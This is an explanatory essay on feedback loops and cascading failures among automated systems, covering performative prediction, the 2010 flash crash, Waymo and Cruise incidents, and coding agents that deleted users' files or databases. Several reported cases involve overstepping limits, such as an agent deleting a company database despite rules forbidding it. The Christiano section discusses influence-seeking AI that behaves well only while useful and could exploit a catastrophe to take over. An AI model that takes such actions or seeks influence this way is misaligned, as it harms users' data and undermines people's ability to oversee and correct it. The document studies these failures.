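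Their general theorem is that retraining converges if ε < γ/β, where ε limits how far the distribution moves when the settings change, β measures how sharply the slope of the loss can change, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves upward around its minimum. In the example above, with a loss of half the squared error, β and γ are both 1 and ε is the size of b, so the condition is again that the size of b is less than 1. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the theorem's assumptions is dropped. In their simulation, loan applicants adjusted details such as their number of credit lines to get better scores. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little, but did not settle when they could change a lot.

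A stable model may also not have the lowest error. In a simplified version of the paper's coin example, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. Retraining leads to a forecast of 75%, which matches the real chance. A forecast of 83% would raise the real chance to only 77%, but it would have a slightly lower expected squared error (0.183 against 0.188) because the coin would be more predictable. A forecaster could therefore gain by exaggerating, much as the news recommender could gain by narrowing its readers' tastes. Ordinary retraining does not find the forecast with lower error because it treats each round's data as fixed.

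### Two forecasters that are stable only apart

Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model produces the same distribution whenever it is used. This assumption fails when other systems in the same environment are also learning.

Suppose two companies forecast the same delay and drivers respond to both, so that the delay is 10 − 0.6θ₁ − 0.6θ₂. If one company never changes its forecast, each retraining multiplies the other's distance from its stable forecast by −0.6, and the forecast settles. But if both start at 5 and retrain together, their forecasts stay equal, the delay becomes 10 − 1.2θ, and the forecasts swing by growing amounts, as the table's last column shows. Neither company would find the problem by testing its own system against a rival whose forecast was fixed. If they took turns retraining, the swings would die out. Timing can therefore matter as much as the strength of each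 reaction, which is a reason to worry about many copies of one system all responding at once.

Models can also affect one another through training data. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) describes internet users who label their photos with a model, and developers who later collect those labels to train its successor. Suppose a dataset labels 67% of its healthcare workers as nurses, and the photos give no clue whether a person is a doctor or a nurse. A model that always picks the likelier label will call every new person a nurse. If developers add as many of these newly labeled photos as the dataset already contains, the share labeled as nurses rises to 83%. A model that picks labels at random in the existing proportions keeps the share at 67%, although it gets more individual photos wrong.

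Taori and Hashimoto prove that this feedback can stay within limits. If people add m new examples per round and the model adds k, total bias grows by at most (m + k)/m times the bias that one round of training introduces. The limit is twice that bias when m and k are equal, and ten times when the model adds nine examples for each human one. In their experiments, feedback was stable in a simple image task but greatly increased gender bias when models labelled people's roles in pictures. Toxic and repetitive text also increased, though much less when language models sampled their words at random than when they searched for the most probable text. The theorem assumes that people keep supplying examples from the original distribution and that the kinds of photos stay the same, so it does not apply if the systems change what there is to photograph.

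Many loops between interacting systems settle, so these results do not support a general claim that such systems drift out of control. To predict whether a particular loop will settle, engineers first have to notice that their systems' predictions are causing the drift. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to detect this.

### Christiano's cascade

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) presents the most serious version of this view. It describes an imagined society in which automated systems do much of the work of companies, law enforcement and the military. Occasionally one fails badly and people deal with it. Christiano warns that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never experience a medium-sized one that shows how much they depend on these systems.

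Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack puts a few systems in conditions they were not trained for, and they fail. Their failures make the disturbance worse, which moves more systems further from their training conditions, and those fail too. Frightened people and disrupted institutions add to the breakdown because they are also outside their normal conditions. Christiano finds it hard to see how people could withstand this without first making a large and expensive effort to depend less on such systems.

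People might also understand too little to intervene. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano says that AI systems may be numerous and fast, and may have seen far more data about their fields than any person. Today someone who deploys an AI system often has to understand the field well, but AI may take over that work too.

The essay combines this cascade with a separate danger. Christiano expects that training may produce systems that seek influence and behave well only while doing so increases their influence. Such systems would have less reason to cooperate once society could no longer recover from a widespread failure. This danger, like the treacherous turn, is a failure of goals, and the cascade doesn't depend on it. Systems with exactly the intended goals could still fail one after another if each relied on the others to behave normally.

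In the comments, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police one another and strengthen the safeguards. Ngo compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at once. Society might not survive that, but it is unlikely unless the leaders can coordinate.

Wei Dai answered that a catastrophe might become a faster or surer way for these systems to gain influence than working within the rules. They might expect people to take back their influence without a catastrophe, or expect to seize resources during the chaos. People might even give them more power to deal with the emergency. Dai doubted that this would take much coordination, and pointed to China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders seized power. Dai thought most leaders today refrain from coups because they would gain nothing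 by them. Ngo replied that coordinating against opposing systems would still be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company, but fairly easy if each had as much as a country.

This exchange is mostly about systems that would choose a catastrophe. Ngo's objection is weaker against an accidental cascade, because a system with a lot to lose will prevent one only if it can predict it. To do that, it would need a world model that covers how the other systems behave when they are also in unfamiliar conditions. Ngo later also objected that the scenario is too vague to show which shocks society could recover from, or whether AI would need to control armies or basic infrastructure, and he lowered the probability he gave it. Christiano described the scenario as a likely form of failure if people don't solve alignment, but he thought they probably would solve it well enough to avoid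 catastrophe.

### The flash crash of May 2010

A fast cascade among automated systems has already happened in financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, major US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published a joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

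They traced the fall to a large investor who used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program followed a fixed rule, not a learned model, so it had no training distribution to leave. But the rule was based on the assumption that heavy trading meant the market could absorb more sales.

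In the flash crash of May 2010, an automated selling program's own sales helped make trading volume a misleading sign of liquidity. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell very quickly, absorbed the first sales along with other buyers, but then began to sell too. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that this trading raised the volume, and the program responded by selling faster. At the worst point, high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth among themselves, trading 27,000 in 14 seconds. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators' conclusion that high volume "is not necessarily a reliable indicator of market liquidity", especially in volatile times.

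The feedback has the same form as the forecasting example. Suppose other trading produces a contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times in the following minute. The volume V then follows

V(t+1) = a + 0.09k × V(t).

If each contract changes hands once, volume settles 10% above a. If it changes hands five times, volume settles 82% above a. If it changes hands twelve times, 0.09k exceeds 1, and volume keeps growing until the program has nothing left to sell. These values of k are only illustrations, but they show how the same rule can be harmless in a calm market and become unstable when other programs trade faster.

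The E-Mini then fell about 3% in four minutes. Traders who profit from price differences between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which pushed down share prices too. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points, then recovered to end the day 348 points down.

Sources disagree about how much of this the selling program caused. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that liquidity had fallen by 55% before the sale began. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that the official explanation did not convince everyone in the industry.

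In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared trading records from the day of the crash with those from the three days before. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This fits the view well, since systems can push one another into trouble even when each behaves as usual.

The crash is much weaker evidence for Christiano's scenario, because the market recovered within minutes. According to the joint report, an automatic safeguard paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied. People could stop this cascade because an exchange can halt all trading at once and share prices can go back up. A power grid or a hospital can't simply stop for a few seconds while its operators wait for conditions to improve.

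### San Francisco's blackout of December 2025

The second event involved many cars running the same software. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published by Waymo, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many asked for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

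A queue of this kind can start growing suddenly, once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 100 requests a minute. They keep up with 90 a minute, but at 120 a minute the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting, and a new request will wait 12 minutes. (Waymo has not published the real figures.) A single test car at a dark signal, or even a few dozen, would get an answer promptly. Waymo writes that the procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

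The power failure was external, so the cars caused only part of this shift. They mostly handled the dark signals correctly, but answers to their requests took longer because other cars were sending requests too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that images from that day showed some robotaxis blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. That may be difficult if the software and the remote staff treat every car as independent. Smith also speculates that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would explain.

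Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It has since begun giving the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests for help in the next blackout, but it doesn't cover other events that might make a whole fleet request help at once. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency planning that also covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and cities where many people depend on driverless cars.

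## What happened when deployed systems acted on a false picture of their own effects

Waymo's cars mostly read San Francisco's unlit traffic lights correctly, but a queue for human help delayed them. In other accidents, a system changed its surroundings and then acted as if something else had happened. News coverage often groups these accidents with any case in which an AI system destroyed something, but four questions help to tell the two apart.

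1. Did the system's earlier act produce the condition in which it failed?
2. Was that condition unlike the ones its developers built or trained it for?
3. Did the system have a false picture of the condition?
4. Would a true picture have changed what it did next?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the system caused a shift and its world model did not reflect it. If someone else produced the condition, the shift came from outside, as when a crash predictor trained on summer data fails in snow. If the condition was familiar, the system made an ordinary mistake. A system with a true picture of its effects may still do damage because it has the wrong goal or ignores an instruction. Sometimes a true picture would not help, as when a car is already sliding on ice and can't stop.

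### Cruise, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossed a street against the signal and stopped in front of a Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, and then fled.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise and published its findings with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a timeline. The table gives the main events, in seconds before or after the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

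| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software predicts paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that could meet, but does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, in view of the Cruise car's camera |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
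| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software classes this as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The slipping wheel triggers a fault mode that slows the car |
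| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

She survived with severe injuries. Pulling over was meant to get the car safely out of traffic after a collision. The software could also keep the car where it was, and it chose between the two partly based on its diagnosis of the collision. That diagnosis relied on its last estimates of where nearby objects were. By then its tracking of the pedestrian had failed, and the car's body largely hid her from its laser sensors. An error in the car's map also contributed to the decision to move. Exponent identified no hardware or software fault, so the design was inadequate for this situation.

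The accident would not have happened without the Nissan, as Quinn Emanuel's report stresses. But Exponent calculated that the Cruise car would have missed the pedestrian completely if it had begun braking when she entered its lane. Its software ordered braking about half a second later. The car ran over her and stopped with her trapped underneath, which created the condition that mattered for the dragging.

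The situation was also far from what the developers had planned for. Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the software could have kept track of the pedestrian. These remarks served the company's interests, and Koopman argues that a robotaxi has to respond sensibly to accidents that other drivers start. But even if the situation was foreseeable, the design could still have left it out. Such accidents are also hard to practise, because engineers have to use dummies or simulations instead of real people.

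The evidence for a false picture is unusually good because the car recorded what its software detected and how it classified it. The pedestrian's feet and lower legs stayed in view of a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs after the collision but did not classify or track them. Before the collision, it had braked on the assumption that the unidentified object ahead might be a person. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, a second article by Koopman, compares what followed to forgetting that the car had just run over a presumed pedestrian. The software needed a world model in which a person who disappears from view is probably still nearby, and a better camera would not have provided one.

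A correct diagnosis would probably have kept the car still. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation two weeks after the crash. Its closing file, *ODI Resume* (2025), records that Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles that November. Cruise described the defect as the car trying to pull over when it should have stayed where it was, and told the regulator that with the update the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. This is the company's own assessment, but Exponent also accepted that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without checking. Koopman points out that even without a better diagnosis, the car could have avoided the dragging by waiting for its remote assistance team, which connected within five seconds of the impact but after the car had started moving.

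Without the slipping wheel, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. It slowed because it was not moving as commanded, and the software never recognised that someone was underneath.

Koopman warns that Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted and recommends assuming that both documents present Cruise as favourably as possible. The details unfavourable to Cruise, such as the half-second delay and the visible legs, are therefore more credible than the rest.

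### Gemini CLI, July 2025

Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent. Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at a cybersecurity company, asked it to move the files from his coding experiments into a new folder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed. Its next commands overwrote all but one of the files.

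WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) explains how moving files can destroy them. If a Windows user tries to move a file to a folder that doesn't exist, Windows renames the file to the intended folder's name instead. The next file moved to the same place gets the same name and overwrites the first. With three files and a missing folder called "project", the sequence would run as follows.

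| Command | What the agent assumed | What was on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Create "project" | An empty folder | No folder |
| Move file A | A folder containing A | A file called "project" with A's contents |
| Move file B | A folder containing A and B | A file called "project" with B's contents |
| Move file C | A folder containing A, B and C | A file called "project" with C's contents |

The first move destroys nothing, but every later move destroys one file. If the agent had listed the contents of the disk after the first move, it could have renamed the file and started again.

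The agent's failed command left the disk unchanged, so the agent had not caused the folder to be missing. But its first move put a file where the folder should have been, and all the losses came after that.

The agent kept acting on the false picture after the moves. When Gupta couldn't find the files, it tried to recover them from the folder that had never existed. This attempt is better evidence of the false picture than the agent's later confession of "gross incompetence", which Slashdot quotes. A language model writes such a confession in reply to an unhappy user, and it may not describe what led to the earlier commands. With an accurate picture, the agent would almost certainly have acted differently, because the obvious response to a missing folder is to create it.

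It is less clear that the condition was unfamiliar. Commands often fail in ordinary computing, and outsiders don't know how often the agent saw such failures in training. The agent may have made a simple mistake in a familiar situation, which then led it into an unfamiliar one. That would still be compounding error, but it would start with the agent failing to read or interpret the result of a command, and better training on familiar cases might prevent it.

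The database entry rests on one news report and a session log that Gupta posted. The log makes the account more detailed than most complaints about coding agents, but it also comes from the user.

### Claude Code, September 2026

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a working project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer available. According to a Russian news report, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss.

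The project was software for analysing historical stock-option data. The developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the first ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a test copy of the project. The agent found that an existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote a new script to delete the old mirror first.

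The old copy contained 614 *junctions*, which look like ordinary folders in Windows but lead to folders elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the developer's real files. The agent's script followed them and deleted what it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 were files in the old copy that it was supposed to delete. By the developer's count, the rest belonged to the live project.

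The script also deleted much of the data that Git, the program that stores a project's earlier versions, needed to work. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents needed to restore them. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another server. The script made about 540 deletions a second, too fast for anyone to stop it in time. The agent reported that it had broken something only after the script had finished.

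This was a self-caused shift only if the agent made the junctions, and the published accounts do not establish who did. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes how the agent mistook them for real folders but not how they came to be there. The existing script may offer a clue, because whoever set up the mirror probably also created the junctions, but that could have been the developer or the agent in an earlier session. If it was the developer, the agent made a single bad prediction about a condition it had not caused. The script also ran from start to finish without returning to the agent, so the agent could not respond to the first deletions.

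The agent's script treated links to live files as part of a disposable copy. A test copy full of links to the originals is unusual enough to mislead an agent that had handled ten related jobs well, though this doesn't show that its training lacked such cases. The agent could have removed the old mirror safely by deleting the links without following them. It probably would have done so if it had recognised the links, because it had been trying to work on the mirror and not on the originals.

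In a different Claude Code case, the agent did create the condition that led to its mistake. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs from the rest of a computer, describes a November 2025 bug report in which Claude Code mistakenly created a folder named "~". In many command shells, the programs that interpret typed commands, an unquoted tilde stands for the user's home directory, where most of a person's files are. When the agent later tried to delete the folder, it left out the quotation marks, so the shell deleted the home directory instead.

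This case probably meets all four conditions. A folder called "~" is very unusual, the agent had made it, and quotation marks around the name would have prevented the loss. The agent was right that the folder existed but wrong about what its command would do. Docker has a commercial interest in stories like this and relies on a user's bug report, but the account is plausible because the sequence depends on standard shell behaviour.

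The Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes another deletion that may belong here. The agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it to undo an earlier error.

### Destructive errors of a different kind

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, gave a routine task to a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) recounts that the agent found a mismatch in login credentials and, to fix it, deleted the database volume that stored the company's data. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

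Neither the agent's earlier actions nor an unfamiliar condition seems to explain this. Credential mismatches are common, and nothing in the reports suggests the agent caused this one. The agent had also broken a rule. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that Cursor's instructions and the company's own should both have prevented the deletion. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes him as writing that "both safeguards failed simultaneously".

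The agent may still have had a false belief. In the message Mallett quotes, it called deleting a database volume the most destructive action possible, which suggests it had the relevant general knowledge. But another line, quoted in the headline of Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'*, suggests it was wrong about something specific. Both statements came after the event and deserve the same caution as Gemini's confession. Even if the agent guessed wrongly, its mistake was not about a change it had made.

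In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, describes losing about 240 gigabytes after moving several standard Windows folders to a second drive. The agent may well have misunderstood this unusual arrangement, but the user had created it, so the case doesn't show an agent failing under conditions its own actions created.

| Case | Did its earlier act produce the condition? | Was the condition unfamiliar? | Was the picture false? | Would a true one have changed the next act? |
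|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | Yes, together with the Nissan | Yes | Yes | Very likely |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Yes, from the first move on | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code, November 2025 | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Unknown | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | No | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Codex | No | Probably | Probably | Probably |

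The two kinds of error can call for different remedies. Checking the disk after every command would probably have saved most of Gupta's files, but the same check would have come nine seconds too late to save the PocketOS database. PocketOS needed a safeguard that would block the deletion whatever the agent decided. Some protections, such as backups that the agent can't reach, work against both kinds of error.

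### How often does this happen?

The Cruise crash is documented well enough to prove that this failure occurs outside the laboratory. Together with the software cases, it shows that the failure can occur in systems as different as a car with laser sensors and a language model typing commands. The damage can also happen quickly. The Cruise car moved again a twentieth of a second after it stopped, and Claude Code's script finished in under two minutes.

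We can't calculate a failure rate from this evidence, because that requires both the total number of failures and the number of occasions on which one could have happened. Suppose users publicly report ten such losses in a year in which agents complete 100 million tasks. If one victim in ten reports the loss, there were 100 losses, or one per million tasks. If only one in 10,000 does, there were 100,000 losses, or one per thousand tasks.

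Press coverage is a poor guide to the missing number. Five accounts of the September case all go back to one developer's story: TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, SC Media UK, InternetUA, Antipov's article and the French *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*. In July 2025, the AI Incident Database collected one report on Gemini CLI and five on Replit's coding agent. Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* reports that Replit's agent deleted a live database despite explicit instructions not to modify code. The difference in coverage probably reflects how newsworthy the two stories were.

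The number of entries in an incident database also isn't a count of failures, because one entry can cover several problems. The AI Incident Database lists later cases with the same system, cause and harm as variants of the first, so a hundred repetitions could appear as one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects cases automatically from the news. Its entry *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) combines the deletion of files with a security weakness that could have let outsiders steal data.

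Small losses are also likely to go unreported, since an agent that overwrites one unimportant file may leave no sign that anyone notices. Even a complete list of deletions would not show how many involved an agent misjudging its own effects, because reports often omit the detail needed to tell, as with the 614 junctions. Fortune (2026) calls mistakes in AI-generated code common, but that covers every kind of bug.

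Cruise's records allow a very rough estimate of how often its cars dragged a pedestrian after hitting one. NHTSA analysed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified as relevant to avoiding pedestrians or to the cars' behaviour after a crash. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, and five involved a collision with one. If the October crash was the only one of the five in which the car dragged someone, the rate is 20%, but with so few collisions a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 72%. The records are therefore much better evidence of how rarely the cars hit pedestrians than of how they behaved afterwards.

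A rise in reports would also be hard to interpret, because it could mean that agents were getting less reliable or only that more people were using them for more consequential work. Companies that run coding agents could search their session logs for failed commands and count how often the agent carried on as if the commands had succeeded. Outside researchers can plant a fault in a test environment, where they know the true state of the disk, and see whether the agent notices.

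## Whether agents notice and correct their own errors

An agent that notices it is wrong about its environment can often check again and lose only a few steps. If it doesn't notice, one error can affect everything it does afterwards, as when Google's coding agent kept moving files into a folder that did not exist. To find out how often agents miss their errors, researchers have read thousands of recorded runs step by step and built artificial tasks in which they can compare an agent's beliefs with the truth.

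### After the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT, Gemini and other models. The agents repaired software in 565 runs and analysed biological data in 102. In the other 1,851 they carried out tasks in a Linux terminal, which the researchers call computer use.

Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if the agent committed to a decision rather than just reading something, the decision was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and it led away from every path that could still solve the task. The first two readers agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

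After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. Language models that read the agents' later reasoning judged that in 38.5% of runs the agent never detected the mistake. Agents that did detect it had usually seen an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a similar result from another benchmark, in which agents were worse at detecting and fixing their own errors than at recognising external ones.

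These figures leave out about 43% of the failed runs, in which the readers could not identify any decisive mistake. Those failures seem to have built up from several weak decisions.

Mistakes also came in clusters. In software work, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the terminal tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Errors were 11 to 14 times more likely after a wrong step than after a correct one. The earlier example of compounding error assumed a 90% error rate after a wrong step, which gives an average of ten wrong steps in a row. At the measured rates, the average would be about 1.7 in software and 2.4 in the terminal. These short runs are compatible with the low recovery rate, because an agent can go back to making reasonable decisions without undoing the damage.

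The clustering doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next, because mistakes would also cluster if some runs were harder than others. Suppose no step affects any other, but the error rate is 1% in nine runs out of ten and 40% in the tenth. The next step would then be wrong 33% of the time after a wrong step but only 3.5% of the time after a correct one, because most wrong steps occur in the hard runs. Rahman and colleagues have some better evidence that errors spread. They had language models judge whether each mistake was new or resulted from an earlier one, and the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last.

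### Noticing a mistake without fixing it

Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved nearly three-quarters of the tasks in which they made a mistake. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of such tasks.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. If an agent misunderstands a bug and writes a bad repair, a test fails, and the agent changes the code until the test passes, perhaps without recognising what it had misunderstood. Terminal tasks provide less of this feedback. For example, an agent may realise that a server isn't working but have no test that shows which setting is wrong.

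Within each domain, noticing the mistake made almost no difference to whether the agent solved the task.

| Domain | Solved after noticing | Solved without noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 76% | 76% |
| Terminal tasks | 18% | 16% |

This comparison could hide a real benefit, because the mistakes agents notice may be the more serious ones. The researchers call their results on recovery and detection directional because the samples are smaller than for their other findings. They also did not test their explanation directly by varying the feedback while keeping the tasks the same.

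Agents correct a larger share of their errors when the count includes small slips, such as typing into the wrong box. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors and counted one as repaired if the agent removed that obstacle, whether or not it finished the task. Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors in a set of desktop and browser tasks and 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks, typically within two or three steps. In 172 of the 725 repairs, the agent gave no sign of recognising the error. Repairing only some errors seemed to achieve little. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs in which they repaired every error, compared with 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none.

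Agents miss larger errors partly because the consequences appear late. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,184 failed terminal runs. Half of the runs had gone decisively wrong by step 7, but the first visible sign typically came around step 16. In one run, an agent using GPT-5 tried to enter a project's folder. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked. It built a whole website in the wrong folder before Git reported, 21 steps later, that the folder was not a repository.

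Late error signals only partly explain the failures, because signals appeared about as often in failed runs (72%) as in successful ones (74%). Before the point after which no repair succeeded, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs but only 37% of the failed ones. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent knew that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it and spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem.

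In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found similar neglect in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. A language model annotated the runs. In 68 of them (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and continued unchanged. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the false belief or other faulty state. That last result partly reflects the sample, which contains only failed runs. If a response had worked, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out.

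Wang and colleagues also describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to someone else. Although it had already seen evidence of the mistake twice, it spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

### What a separate checker adds

If agents overlook their own mistakes, another model might catch them. Rahman and colleagues tested this with TRAVERSE, a benchmark they released containing 1,423 of their labelled runs. They asked six large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in each failed run. The best scores were 26.8% on software tasks and 32.3% on terminal tasks. Wrong answers were often close, and GPT-5.5's software score rose from 21.9% to 48.7% when answers within three steps of the mistake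 counted.

Rahman and colleagues then trained Scout, a verifier with only 4 billion parameters, which located first mistakes more accurately than the large models. They trained it first on written analyses of 1,904 labelled runs, then rewarded it for judging steps correctly itself. The main part of the reward was the share of correct steps it accepted multiplied by the share of wrong steps it caught. A verifier that accepted everything or rejected everything would therefore score 0, whereas averaging the two shares would give it 0.5. A smaller part of the reward depended on judging correctly whether the run contained a mistake at all.

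Scout was tested on whether it could improve an agent's results by choosing the best of several attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, its choices raised success from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, they raised success from 75.6% to 78.0%, only about three tasks more than the 77.4% reached when Gemini 3.0 Flash made the choices. Scout also raised success in biological data analysis, which it was not trained on, from 50.1% to 53.2%.

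Choosing among finished attempts doesn't help the agent notice errors during a run. It also requires a fresh copy of the environment for each attempt, so it can't help if the first attempt damages the only copy. In one recorded run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which contained the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still counted as solved. A safety audit found 65 unsafe actions, and human labelers marked 54% of them as correct steps. Scout may make the same mistake, since it learned to match those labels.

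Rahman and colleagues suggest that a verifier could interrupt a run before an error spreads. Zhao and colleagues tested a similar idea by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginning of a run and judge whether the run was already beyond recovery. 82% of its alarms were correct, but it raised an alarm in at most 28.8% of the cases where it should have, and rarely before recovery had become impossible. Telling the model the task's requirements helped, because some errors can be recognized only by knowing what the agent was supposed to do.

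### When the agent's record goes wrong first

These studies use what an agent writes and does as evidence of its beliefs. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, made the beliefs easier to observe by having the agent keep a written record of the world. The agent chose each action based on the record and updated the record after seeing the result. It did this in three artificial tasks: moving objects between rooms and containers, finding a route through locked doors, and running a series of tools that depended on one another's outputs. In each task, a simulator tracked the true state after every step.

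Song and Cai measured two failure times for each run. The *world-state failure time*, τ_W, is the first step at which the average agreement between the record and the truth over the last h steps falls below one half:

(1/h) × [ρ(t) + ρ(t−1) + … + ρ(t−h+1)] < 1/2,

where ρ(t) is the agreement at step t. The *action failure time*, τ_A, is the step at which the agent first tries something the rules don't allow, such as going through a locked door without the key.

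They compared when the record first failed with when the agent took its first invalid action, in runs that collapsed near the limit of what the agent could handle. The record failed first in 71–78% of these runs, depending on the task and model, with a median lead of two steps. In most of the others, both failures came at the same step. The invalid action came first in at most 3% of runs. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on the object-moving task, the record was on average 84% accurate three steps before the first invalid action, then 68%, 51%, and 39% at the step of the action itself.

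This is good evidence that the agents were acting on a false picture by the time they broke the rules. It doesn't show that the false picture was the first error, because the agents could have made a foolish but legal move earlier, and such moves don't count as action failures.

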